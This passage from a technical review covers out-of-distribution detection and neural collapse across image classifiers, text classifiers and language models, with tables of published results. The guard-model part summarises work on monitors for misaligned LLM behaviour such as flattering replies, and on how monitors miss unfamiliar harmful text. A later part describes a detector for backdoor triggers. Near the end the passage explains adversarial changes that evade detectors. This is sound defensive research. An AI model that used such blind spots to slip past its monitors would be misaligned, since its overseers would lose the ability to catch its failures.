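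As this argument would predict, Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation compressed the features, made them sparser and narrowed the range of max logits, so that ID and OOD inputs overlapped more. Performance dropped most for scores that use the network's outputs or particular activation patterns.

SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks (5.2 out of 21), but its results varied a lot. SCALE, ASH and ReAct did their best or nearly their best on the original recipe, probably because researchers had developed them on it. GRAM and fDBD were steadier, with an average AUROC on the other networks only 1.7 and 2.2 points lower, respectively, than on the original one.

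These figures may overstate how well the less steady scores perform, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned each score's settings on a sample that included OOD images. For SCALE and ASH, the main setting is the percentile that separates large activations from small ones. A user who has to guess this percentile for an unusual network would probably get worse results.

### Choosing a score without OOD data

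The choice of score should depend first on the training recipe. For a ResNet trained in the ordinary way, Krumpl and colleagues consider the top-ranked scores on established benchmarks reliable, and on ImageNet that currently favours SCALE. For strongly regularised networks, they recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbours, GRAM or the relative Mahalanobis score. This advice fits transformers less well, since nearest neighbours did worse than NCI on both transformers that Liu and Qin tested. For a large transformer, Mahalanobis++ is probably the better default, given its results across many ImageNet networks.

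The user can also measure the self-duality gap, which needs only the training features and the classifier's weights. When the gap is near 1, scores that use class means or the residual are safer than scores that compare a feature with a class weight, including the angle part of NCI. The evidence for this rule comes mainly from small image sets, and the failed predictions on ImageNet are a reason not to rely on it alone.

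Choosing a score by how well it detects the network's own mistakes requires only labelled ID images, but it can lead to the wrong choice for OOD detection. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, softmax confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 84.8%, while GRAM was no better than guessing at 50.0%. Yet GRAM was almost as good as softmax confidence at separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images, and far better at separating them from misclassified ones.

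Synthetic images, such as the random noise that Liu and Qin used to tune NCI, avoid this problem. Noise is an extreme kind of far-OOD input, so testing on it can reveal a broken score, such as ASH with the wrong sign, but gives little information about how well a score detects new classes that resemble the known ones.

The closest substitute for near-OOD inputs is data from classes left out when training a second copy of the network. This requires a full training run, and the copy has to follow the original's recipe because changing the recipe can change how the scores rank.

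## Language models and text classifiers

The geometric scores compare a feature with class means, class weights or the subspace they span, so using them on text requires deciding what the classes are. A program that sorts customer messages into intents, such as checking a balance or cancelling a card, has a fixed list of classes, like an image classifier. A language model that writes text chooses the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so each token is a class. A detector that scores a whole prompt or answer often has only a collection of familiar texts, without classes. Neural collapse describes fine-tuned text classifiers fairly well and next-token prediction poorly. Most scores on whole texts measure a distance and do not depend on collapse.

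### Classifiers for customer requests

Most text classifiers start from a transformer such as BERT or RoBERTa, pretrained to fill in missing words, which developers then fine-tune on labelled examples. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested such classifiers on requests to dialog systems. One dataset, CLINC150, has 150 intents and 1,000 test requests for actions that no intent covers. These are the results on it, in percent:

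| Network and score | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolutional network, softmax confidence | 94.1 | 24.4 |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 95.2 | 27.8 |
| RoBERTa, softmax confidence | 97.1 | 12.5 |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 98.4 | 7.3 |

The features of the fine-tuned RoBERTa came close to collapse, although the paper does not use the term. On CLINC150, the cosine between two class means averaged 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.08, close to the −0.007 of a simplex with 150 classes. The lengths of the class means varied by about 1%, and the average cosine between a feature and its class mean was 0.96. The class means of the convolutional network were much less spread out, with an average cosine of 0.35.

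Podolskiy and colleagues also broke the Mahalanobis distance down by principal component. In the fine-tuned RoBERTa, OOD requests stood out in the components after the 150th, where the features of 150 tight clusters hardly vary. The distance over these components is the residual with each deviation divided by the ID variance in its direction. Without fine-tuning, ID and OOD requests looked almost the same, so in the fine-tuned model the detector does use a structure that collapse creates.

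The remaining errors resemble those on images. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" as in-distribution. Some test labels were also wrong. For example, a request for today's weather forecast was labeled OOD although weather is one of the intents.

### Whether to fine-tune at all

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*. They compared Mahalanobis distances computed from the features of a RoBERTa model not trained on the classification task with those computed from the features of fine-tuned versions. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

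| ID data | OOD data | Fine-tuned with cross-entropy | Pretrained only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs for a logic task | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 20.6 | 1.2 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 61.8 | 0.4 |
| News items in some categories | News items in other categories | 46.7 | 93.9 |

The pretrained features detect a change of topic or source almost perfectly but are nearly useless for detecting new categories within the same news source. With nearest-neighbour distance, the gap on the news data is smaller (46.5% against 84.5%) but is in the same direction.

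The angles between features explain the difference. In the pretrained network, the class means of the newsgroup posts were 1.5 degrees apart on average, and a post was 4.3 degrees from its class mean. The posts therefore formed one small cluster of overlapping classes, so text from another source fell outside it and a new class of post would fall inside. One epoch of fine-tuning moved the class means 91 degrees apart and widened the clusters to 20 degrees. Uppaal and colleagues report that OOD texts then lie between the class clusters most similar to them, as input D does in the five-point example.

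The pretrained cluster also shows that tightness alone can be misleading. It was more compact than any fine-tuned cluster, yet a classifier on those features did no better than guessing. The pretrained features were not collapsed at all by NC1, which measures the spread within classes relative to the gaps between them.

This also reconciles the two studies. The OOD requests in CLINC150 are short commands to an assistant, like the ID requests, so they are closer to the case of unseen news categories. Fine-tuning helps on CLINC150 because it makes the network represent the differences between intents.

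Fine-tuning for longer made topic changes harder to detect. For a model that first continued pretraining on the newsgroup posts, the AUROC against the sentence pairs fell from 95.5% after one epoch of fine-tuning to 91.9% after ten. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a linear layer on top is not a good alternative, since accuracy reached just 61% after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. A user who expects both kinds of OOD input could keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model to detect changes of topic and use the fine-tuned features to detect new intents, which would roughly double the computation. Yang and colleagues' DINOv2 filter for tissue images works on the same principle.

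The near-perfect results are less impressive than they look. Newsgroup posts differ from sentence pairs in length and format as well as topic, so the features may only reflect style. The short film reviews have the same two labels as the long ones, positive and negative, so flagging them would be an error under the full-spectrum convention.

Both studies are dated because they use RoBERTa, which is tiny by current standards. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) trained large language models to write out the label as text instead of choosing it with a classification layer. A plain cosine distance between features beat the other detectors. That score needs the features of ID texts to point in similar directions, but they don't have to form a simplex.

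### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier, often a language model, that labels text as safe or unsafe. Because it has only two classes, a fully collapsed guard would represent every text by its position on a single line. If a new kind of harmful text were represented at the safe end, the guard would label it safe, and a detector using the same features would treat it as in-distribution.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) adds an OOD detector to a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It averages the token vectors in the second-to-last layer, computes the Mahalanobis distance from this average to the safe and unsafe class means, and flags the text if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold. The method works only if the features are not fully collapsed, because the deviations it measures lie mostly off the line through the two means.

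*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined guard models with a Mahalanobis detector and with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The combination caught more misaligned behaviour than the guard alone on all but one dataset, and the share caught rose by 7 percentage points on average. This gain is useful only if false alarms do not rise with it.

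The study also plotted the activations of a guard model built on Qwen2.5-32B. The Mahalanobis detector helped most on datasets that lay furthest from the axis between safe and unsafe training texts, so the useful signal was again outside the class-mean subspace. Many other test datasets had activations similar to those of the training data. The study attributes this to feature collapse, where the model can lose distinctions that did not matter in training. Perplexity helped where many tokens were unusual, as in flattering replies.

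### Every token as a class

Next-token prediction breaks all the usual conditions for neural collapse. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained a few hundred small language models on children's stories with a vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. An exact simplex would need 29,232 dimensions, but their features had between 64 and 1,024. Some tokens are also far more common than others, and the next token is often ambiguous. For example, more than half of the training sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of those continue with a comma. No model can predict every training token correctly, so training never reaches the terminal phase.

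They still found partial movement towards collapse in larger and longer-trained models:

- Clusters became tighter by their measure (NC1).
- Class means spread more evenly over a sphere, but the cosines between them became less uniform, so they did not approach a simplex (NC2).
- Class weights did not line up more closely with class means (NC3).
- The nearest class mean agreed more often with the model's own prediction (NC4).

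To separate these trends from the effect of size, they trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the data. Validation loss was related to how evenly the means were spread and to nearest-mean agreement (R² = 0.49 for each), but more weakly to tightness (R² = 0.19).

The tightness trend itself may be partly an artefact. For two tokens c and c′, with σ² for the spread of each token's features, their measure is

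(σ_c² + σ_c′²) / (2‖μ_c − μ_c′‖⁴)

Doubling every feature multiplies the numerator by 4 and the denominator by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter of its value even though the clusters keep the same shape. Wu and Papyan report that class means got longer with width and training. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that a measure of this form produced a spurious scaling trend of two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of the paper.

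Abrahao instead measured shares of variance, which do not depend on scale, in 14 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Variation among contexts with the same next token made up 79 to 91% of the features' total variance in 13 of the models and 69% in GPT-2 XL. In a collapsed classifier it would be zero. The share showed no consistent trend with model size, which counts against the idea that larger models are closer to collapse. Much larger models and instruction-tuned models have not been measured.

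The features of contexts followed by the same word have to remain spread out. If every context followed by "the" had the same feature, the model would assign "the" the same probability in all of them, even though it is almost certain in some and only possible in others.

Abrahao proves a related lower bound for a category of two tokens, a and b. Let q be the probability of a in a given context when only these two are possible, q̄ its average over contexts, I the information that the context provides about the choice, R a limit on the length of w_a − w_b, and D the average squared distance of the features from their mean. Then

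D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

The proof has three steps:

1. If the context provides information about the choice, q must vary, and its variance is at least q̄(1 − q̄) I.
2. q is a sigmoid function of the difference between the two logits, and a sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. The variance of the logit difference is therefore at least 16 times that of q.
3. The logit difference is (w_a − w_b) · h plus a constant, so its variance is at most R²D.

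The paper's title is stronger than this result. The bound applies to the two tokens together, and it would still hold if each token's features were all at a single point, as long as the two points differed. It therefore rules out the collapse of a category, but not of a token. The bound is also loose, since the variance of the logit difference in 286 token pairs was typically 21 times the bound's minimum.

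Abrahao also points out that an average cosine of −1/(C−1) between centred class means, a common piece of evidence for a simplex, does not show that they form one. Centred means of equal length always have this average because they sum to zero. For example, take four centred means, two at (1, 0) and two at (−1, 0). Two of the six pairs have cosine 1 and four have cosine −1, so the average is −1/3, the value for a simplex of four classes, even though the means coincide in pairs. Detecting a simplex requires measuring the spread of the cosines.

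The geometry also changes during training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each of eight labels stood for one combination of colour and shape. Early on, the features of labels that shared a colour or a shape lay close together. With enough capacity and training time, the features of all eight labels became equally separated. In Pythia, a set of real language models, Abrahao found by contrast that the share of variance between broad categories of tokens peaked at 15 to 21% early in training, fell to about 6%, then partly recovered in four of six model sizes. A detector that relies on such categories may therefore behave differently on a checkpoint from the middle of training.

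### Collapse-based scores for wrong answers

In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) applied NCI and fDBD to the layer that predicts the next token. They computed each score for every generated token, averaged it over the answer, and treated a low average as a sign that the answer was wrong. This task differs from OOD detection because a model can answer a familiar kind of question wrongly or an unfamiliar one correctly.

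NCI needs the global mean of the training features, which is impractical to compute for a language model's training data. They replaced it with the point where the logits vary least across the vocabulary. In Llama-3.2-3B, whose final layer has no biases, this point is the origin. They also dropped NCI's norm term, so the score reduces to

cos(w_c, h) × ‖w_c‖ = z_max / ‖h‖

which is the max logit divided by the feature norm. For fDBD they could average over all the other tokens or only the most likely ones, which made little difference.

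These are the AUROC values, in percent, for telling right from wrong answers to commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and AQuA). SelfCheckGPT checks several sampled answers for contradictions.

| Model | Score | CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 63.2 | 69.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SelfCheckGPT | 64.2 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
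| Llama-3.2-3B | NCI | 66.1 | 76.3 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | fDBD, all tokens | 68.2 | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Perplexity | 61.9 | 71.5 | 71.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SelfCheckGPT | 60.2 | 76.2 | 70.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | NCI | 71.6 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | fDBD, all tokens | 71.5 | 77.2 | 77.1 |

Both scores beat perplexity in all six comparisons, by 2 to 10 points, and add under a millisecond per token. The AQuA figures are uncertain by roughly 3 points because the dataset has only 254 questions. Liu and colleagues note that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long.

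The formulas come from neural collapse, but that justification does not carry over to language models. NCI assumes that features line up with class weights once the global mean is subtracted, and Wu and Papyan found no growing alignment between weights and class means in next-token prediction. When Liu and colleagues subtracted a mean estimated from CSQA training questions, AUROC fell from 66.1% to 62.8%. This result does not support the collapse account, though the sample is too narrow to be conclusive. The scores are better understood as measuring how strongly the model prefers one token, corrected for feature length.

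Internal signals may also add less than such comparisons suggest, because perplexity is a weak baseline. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the information available from a model's outputs into one strong baseline. Adding the model's hidden states, the vectors that each layer computes for each token, raised AUROC by only about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.

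### Scores on a whole prompt or answer

Scoring a whole text requires choosing a layer and reducing the token vectors to one. Uppaal and colleagues used the vector of a special token at the start of the text. In models that read from left to right, the first token's vector contains no information about later tokens, so detectors commonly use the vector of the last prompt token or, as in AdaptiveGuard, the average over all tokens.

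Averaging a text's token features can hide what makes the text unusual. Suppose a familiar text has two tokens with features (5, 1) and (5, −1), and an unfamiliar one has (5, 6) and (5, −6). Both average to (5, 0). *AP-OOD* (2026) addresses this by using information from individual tokens, and reports better detection for summarisation and translation models. It measures how far a text is from familiar ones and does not use feature collapse.

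Cosine and length can also mislead. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) split the cosine between two token vectors into the contribution of each coordinate,

u_i v_i / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

and found that a few "rogue" coordinates dominate it in several transformer language models. For example, (30, 1, −1) and (30, −1, 1) have a cosine of 0.996, although they are exact opposites in every coordinate but the first. That coordinate also accounts for 99.8% of their squared length, so the feature norm measures almost nothing else. The Mahalanobis distance largely avoids this, because it measures each coordinate from its mean and relative to its spread. The problem has outlasted the older models in part, since Abrahao still had to treat GPT-2's last layer as an exception for this reason.

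Without classes, the simplest Mahalanobis score fits one Gaussian to all the familiar texts. *Rainproof* (2022) showed that this fails when the texts form several clusters. If the familiar texts form two equal clusters centered at −5 and 5 in some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1, a text at 0 is five standard deviations from both centers. The score still ranks that text as the most typical of all, because 0 is the overall mean.

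The relative Mahalanobis distance addresses a different weakness, that some directions vary a lot in any text. It subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian:

RMD(h) = d(h) − d_0(h)

where d is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the in-domain data and d_0 the same distance to the background. For classifiers, as in Müller and Hein's tests, the background is all the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) extended the idea to models that turn one text into another, such as translators, and applied it to embeddings of both the input and the output. A Gaussian's log-likelihood is −d/2 plus a constant, so RMD ranks texts by how much more likely they are under the in-domain Gaussian than under the background.

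For example, suppose both Gaussians have mean zero, with variances (1, 100) for in-domain text and (25, 100) for the background. The features (3, 0) and (0, 30) both have a plain distance of 9, but their relative distances are 9 − 0.36 = 8.64 and 9 − 9 = 0. The relative score flags only the first, which deviates in the direction where in-domain text varies less than the background. This calculation does not require the features to be collapsed.

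The choice of layer is harder to settle, because the informative layer depends on the model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The signal appeared in the middle layers of Llama-3, in the middle to late layers of Qwen and in the late layers of Gemma-2. The method therefore monitors every layer. At the last prompt token, it takes the change from each layer to the next,

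δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ

subtracts the average change on clean prompts, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and uses the length of the result as that layer's score. It then combines the layers into one number. As in the residuals of pathology images, the strongest signals were in the directions where normal inputs hardly vary.

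## Inputs altered on purpose to look familiar

Nobody chose the inputs in the benchmarks described so far with the detector in mind, but someone who wants an image to pass can change it slightly until its score clears the threshold. Researchers limit the size of such changes, usually by capping how far any pixel value may move. For CIFAR images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the usual cap is 8/255, which people barely notice. A detector is robust in this sense if its decisions survive such changes, whereas EPA's title refers to steadiness across networks.

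Someone can alter an OOD image so that the detector accepts it, or alter an ID image so that the detector rejects it. Some studies instead alter ID images to make the classifier choose the wrong class, then check whether a detector flags them. A detector can pass that test and still fail on images altered to change its score.

### How far an input has to move

Suppose that a detector accepts any feature within a distance t of a class mean, and that the encoder f moves features at most L times as far as the input moves:

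‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

Here δ is the change to the input x, and its length is computed over all the pixel values. L is called a Lipschitz constant. If an OOD feature starts at distance r from the nearest class mean and ends within t of it, the triangle inequality gives r ≤ L‖δ‖ + t, so

‖δ‖ ≥ (r − t)/L

By the same argument, an ID input with r < t needs a change of at least (t − r)/L before the detector rejects it. For input C, the difference from the mean of class 1 is (−7, 1, 8), so r = √114 = 10.68. With t = 2 and L = 5, the five inputs need at least these changes:

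| Input | Distance r | Smallest change that could flip the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (ID) | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 9.01 | 1.40 |
| C | 10.68 | 1.74 |
| D | 9.17 | 1.43 |
| E | 1.74 | none needed, already accepted |

A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Moving each by 8/255 gives a change of length √3072 × 8/255, also 1.74. The bound therefore just about protects C at the usual cap, but not B or D.

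Input A has almost no protection. Raising t to 5 would increase its bound to 0.70 but lower C's to 1.14. The two bounds always sum to (10.68 − 1.50)/5 = 1.84, so changing t only shifts protection between ID and OOD inputs.

Scores that use only direction are easier to fool when the feature is short, because they accept a cone around each class direction and all the cones meet at the origin. Moving B's feature by 0.36, from (1, 0.2, 0.3) to (1, 0, 0), gives it a cosine of 1 with class 1. With L = 5, the bound on the input change is at most 0.07 instead of 1.40.

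### Why L is usually too large

Standard training rewards correct, confident predictions and does nothing to limit the Lipschitz constant L. The product of the layers' own Lipschitz constants is a simple upper bound on L, but the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that this bound is usually far larger than L.

Direct measurements still show high sensitivity. In a ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues examined, the gap between the two largest logits fell from 10.2 to 0 when a CIFAR-10 image was changed by a distance of about 0.07. The average rate, about 146 per unit of distance, is roughly 100 times the maximum for a network whose logits have L = 1. With L = 100, the bound for input C would be 0.09, less than half a brightness step (1/255) per pixel value.

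Standard attention layers, which vision transformers use, have no finite Lipschitz constant L over all inputs. Architectural constraints, such as those that preserve distances, can bound L, though the bound is often loose.

Collapse also prevents L from being very small. The class means in the example are 17.3 apart, and in a collapsed network any two training images from different classes have features that far apart, even if the images look alike. If the closest such pair differs by 5 in pixel space, L is at least 17.3/5, or about 3.5. Shrinking all the features would lower L, but it would shrink r and t by the same factor and leave the bound unchanged.

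### Whether collapse helps or hurts

Some researchers expected collapse to make networks more robust, because it puts the classes as far apart as possible. *Neural Collapse*, a 2022 review, lists adversarial robustness among the benefits of simplex-like geometry. This argument is weak because it concerns distances between features, while an attacker changes the input image.

Tight clusters protect against random changes to an input, because the accepted region fills a tiny part of the feature space and a random change rarely moves the features into it. But the region has only as many centres as there are classes, and these stay fixed after training, so an attacker can alter the input to move its features toward the nearest one.

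Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed this difference in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. In standard CIFAR-10 networks, Gaussian noise barely disturbed the collapsed training features, but deliberate changes capped at 8/255 moved them from their own class mean to within a small angle of another class's mean. By angle, such an image looks like a normal member of the wrong class. Feature lengths varied more, so a detector that uses length might still detect some of these images.

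Su and colleagues also tested adversarial training. It produced robust networks that still collapsed, with original and altered training images forming the same simplex. TRADES, another robust training method, produced robust networks without collapse. Collapse is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a classifier to be robust.

These experiments did not include OOD inputs. No published study seems to have varied the degree of collapse and then measured OOD detection on altered inputs, so the effect of collapse on detecting such inputs is unknown. Robust training cannot isolate this effect because it changes sensitivity, accuracy and cluster tightness together. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces more confounders by combining adversarial training with changes to feature geometry and a smoother loss landscape.

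### Detectors tested on altered inputs

In an early study, *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) reported that detectors that caught close to 85% of ordinary OOD inputs missed up to 99.8% of altered ones. The classifier's average confidence on OOD images rose from 0.53 to 1.00 after the changes.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested a vision transformer with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and eight OOD sets. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 99.5% on unaltered images. With changes capped at 8/255, this fell to 49.5% when only the OOD images were altered, 13.6% when only the ID images were, and 0.0% when both were. The AUROC of softmax confidence started at 97.5% and fell further when only the OOD images were altered (17.2%) than when only the ID images were (44.8%). The Mahalanobis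 result resembles the case of input A, which is close to a tight threshold and easy to push out.

fDBD, which reduces to a cosine under full collapse, holds up somewhat better than logit scores. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) tested it in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. On unaltered images from the same benchmark, Liu and Qin measured 89.4% for fDBD and 89.8% for softmax confidence. These are the AUROC values, in percent, after changes aimed at each score:

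| Score | ID altered, 2/255 | OOD altered, 2/255 | ID altered, 8/255 | OOD altered, 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 68.4 | 57.8 | 27.9 | 3.8 |
| Energy | 72.3 | 55.2 | 20.8 | 3.2 |
| fDBD | 76.2 | 69.5 | 35.5 | 17.9 |

One likely reason for fDBD's advantage is that lengthening a feature raises a logit score but not an angle. But fDBD is still well below chance at 8/255, and with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it was already close to chance at 2/255 (54.7% and 51.2%).

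The results are different when the changes target only the classifier. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) altered ImageNet images by up to 4/255 to fool a ResNet-50 and tested how well 16 detectors separated them from the originals. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.1% and ViM 5.2%, so both almost always scored the altered images as more familiar than the originals. Nearest neighbours reached 55.7% and the Mahalanobis score 99.95%.

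The Mahalanobis score probably succeeds because strong changes also push features in directions where ID features hardly vary. The score's AUROC fell to 49.2% on inputs altered by a method that looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found the same pattern on a different set of networks. After changes of 8/255 to the inputs, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 2.3% and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 88%. But these changes were not designed to evade the detector. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a Mahalanobis detector that caught every altered image until the changes were designed to evade it.

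Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested OSAD, a defence that trains on altered ID images, and found an AUROC of 81.3% when the attack targeted the classifier and 54.4% when it targeted the detector.

### Training against altered inputs

Adversarial training on ID images alone does not protect against altered OOD images. In tests by Sehwag and colleagues, it limited the success rate of attacks that altered ID images to 22.9%, but attacks that started from random noise succeeded 87.9% of the time. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) also trained on altered outliers. They reported that this method, ALOE, improved AUROC by 58.4% on CIFAR-10. Azizmalayeri and colleagues note that the original tests used changes of only 1/255. When they retrained ALOE for changes of 8/255, it still performed worse than chance when both ID and OOD images were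 altered.

The paper's own method, ATD, uses a classifier trained on altered ID images as its encoder. On top of it, a small network learns to tell ID features from OOD ones, using altered ID images, altered photographs of food as outliers, and artificial OOD features from a generator. The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255.

| Method | Unaltered | ID altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
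| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust encoder, Mahalanobis score | 78.9 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 36.9 |
| ALOE, softmax confidence | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |
| ATD with an ordinary encoder | 70.6 | 26.3 | 14.7 | 2.9 |

The last row fits the Lipschitz argument. If small input changes can move a feature almost anywhere, even a careful detector on top of the encoder can't correct for that. The first row shows that a robust encoder alone is not enough either.

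ATD's AUROC on unaltered images is about 5 points lower than that of the Mahalanobis score on the vision transformer, though the networks also differ. On CIFAR-100, ATD reached 87.7% on unaltered images and 55.3% when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were altered.

Adversarial training can cause a large drop in classification accuracy. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Sehwag and colleagues used, a standard WideResNet was 95.1% accurate and its adversarially trained version 87.2%. These networks are dated, but according to Brau and colleagues, the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier still gets only 74% of altered images right, even after training on 300 million generated images.

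### Smoothing and guarantees

*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes PRO, a post-hoc defence that needs no retraining. It builds on the observation that small changes affect the scores of ID inputs less than those of OOD inputs. PRO replaces each input's score with the lowest score it can find among inputs within a small distance. In the tests by Stoica and colleagues at 8/255, PRO raised fDBD's AUROC from 35.5% to 54.1% on altered ID images, but only from 17.9% to 19.6% on altered OOD images.

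Stoica and colleagues propose ROSS, which adds random noise to 25 copies of the input and scores each one. It takes the median score and adds a bonus if the median is high and the scores vary little. Combined with fDBD, it reached about 59% at 8/255 in both directions and 86.6% on unaltered images, about 3 points below plain fDBD. Their main tests attacked the underlying score, not ROSS itself. A small test that targeted ROSS directly did less damage, but a better-designed attack might do more.

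ROSS performs worse on unaltered images as the noise increases. With the entropy-based score GEN and noise of standard deviation 0.025, it had an AUROC of 91.2% on unaltered images and 18.9% on altered OOD images at 8/255. With noise of 0.1, the figures were 84.7% and 54.3%, and with noise of 0.25 they were 58.8% and 50.5%.

These measurements do not guarantee robustness. Defences without a guarantee have a poor record, and Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) broke two published ones in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. They also built a classifier that has provably robust OOD detection and keeps its ordinary accuracy high.

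Building networks with a small, known L also gives a guarantee. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses networks with L = 1 to recognise a single class. A small change can then disguise only inputs that were already close to normal, because stranger ones need larger changes. The protected distance is often small, though. Brau and colleagues give an example of a CIFAR-10 image that such a network protects up to 0.24, far short of 1.74.

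Averaging over noise can also give a guarantee for an existing network. Let s be a score between 0 and 1, and let ŝ(x) be its average over copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Then Φ⁻¹(ŝ(x)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. An OOD input with an average score of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5 therefore needs a change of at least

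σ × (Φ⁻¹(0.5) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) = 2.33σ

If a classifier gives the same answer on 99% of copies of an image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1, randomized smoothing guarantees that answer against changes up to an L2 distance of 0.23. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value in a CIFAR image would take σ = 0.75, which is enough noise to obscure an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Its guarantee holds for any architecture and needs no extra training of the classifier. Averaged over all the paper's detection measures, the gain over earlier approaches was about 13% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100.
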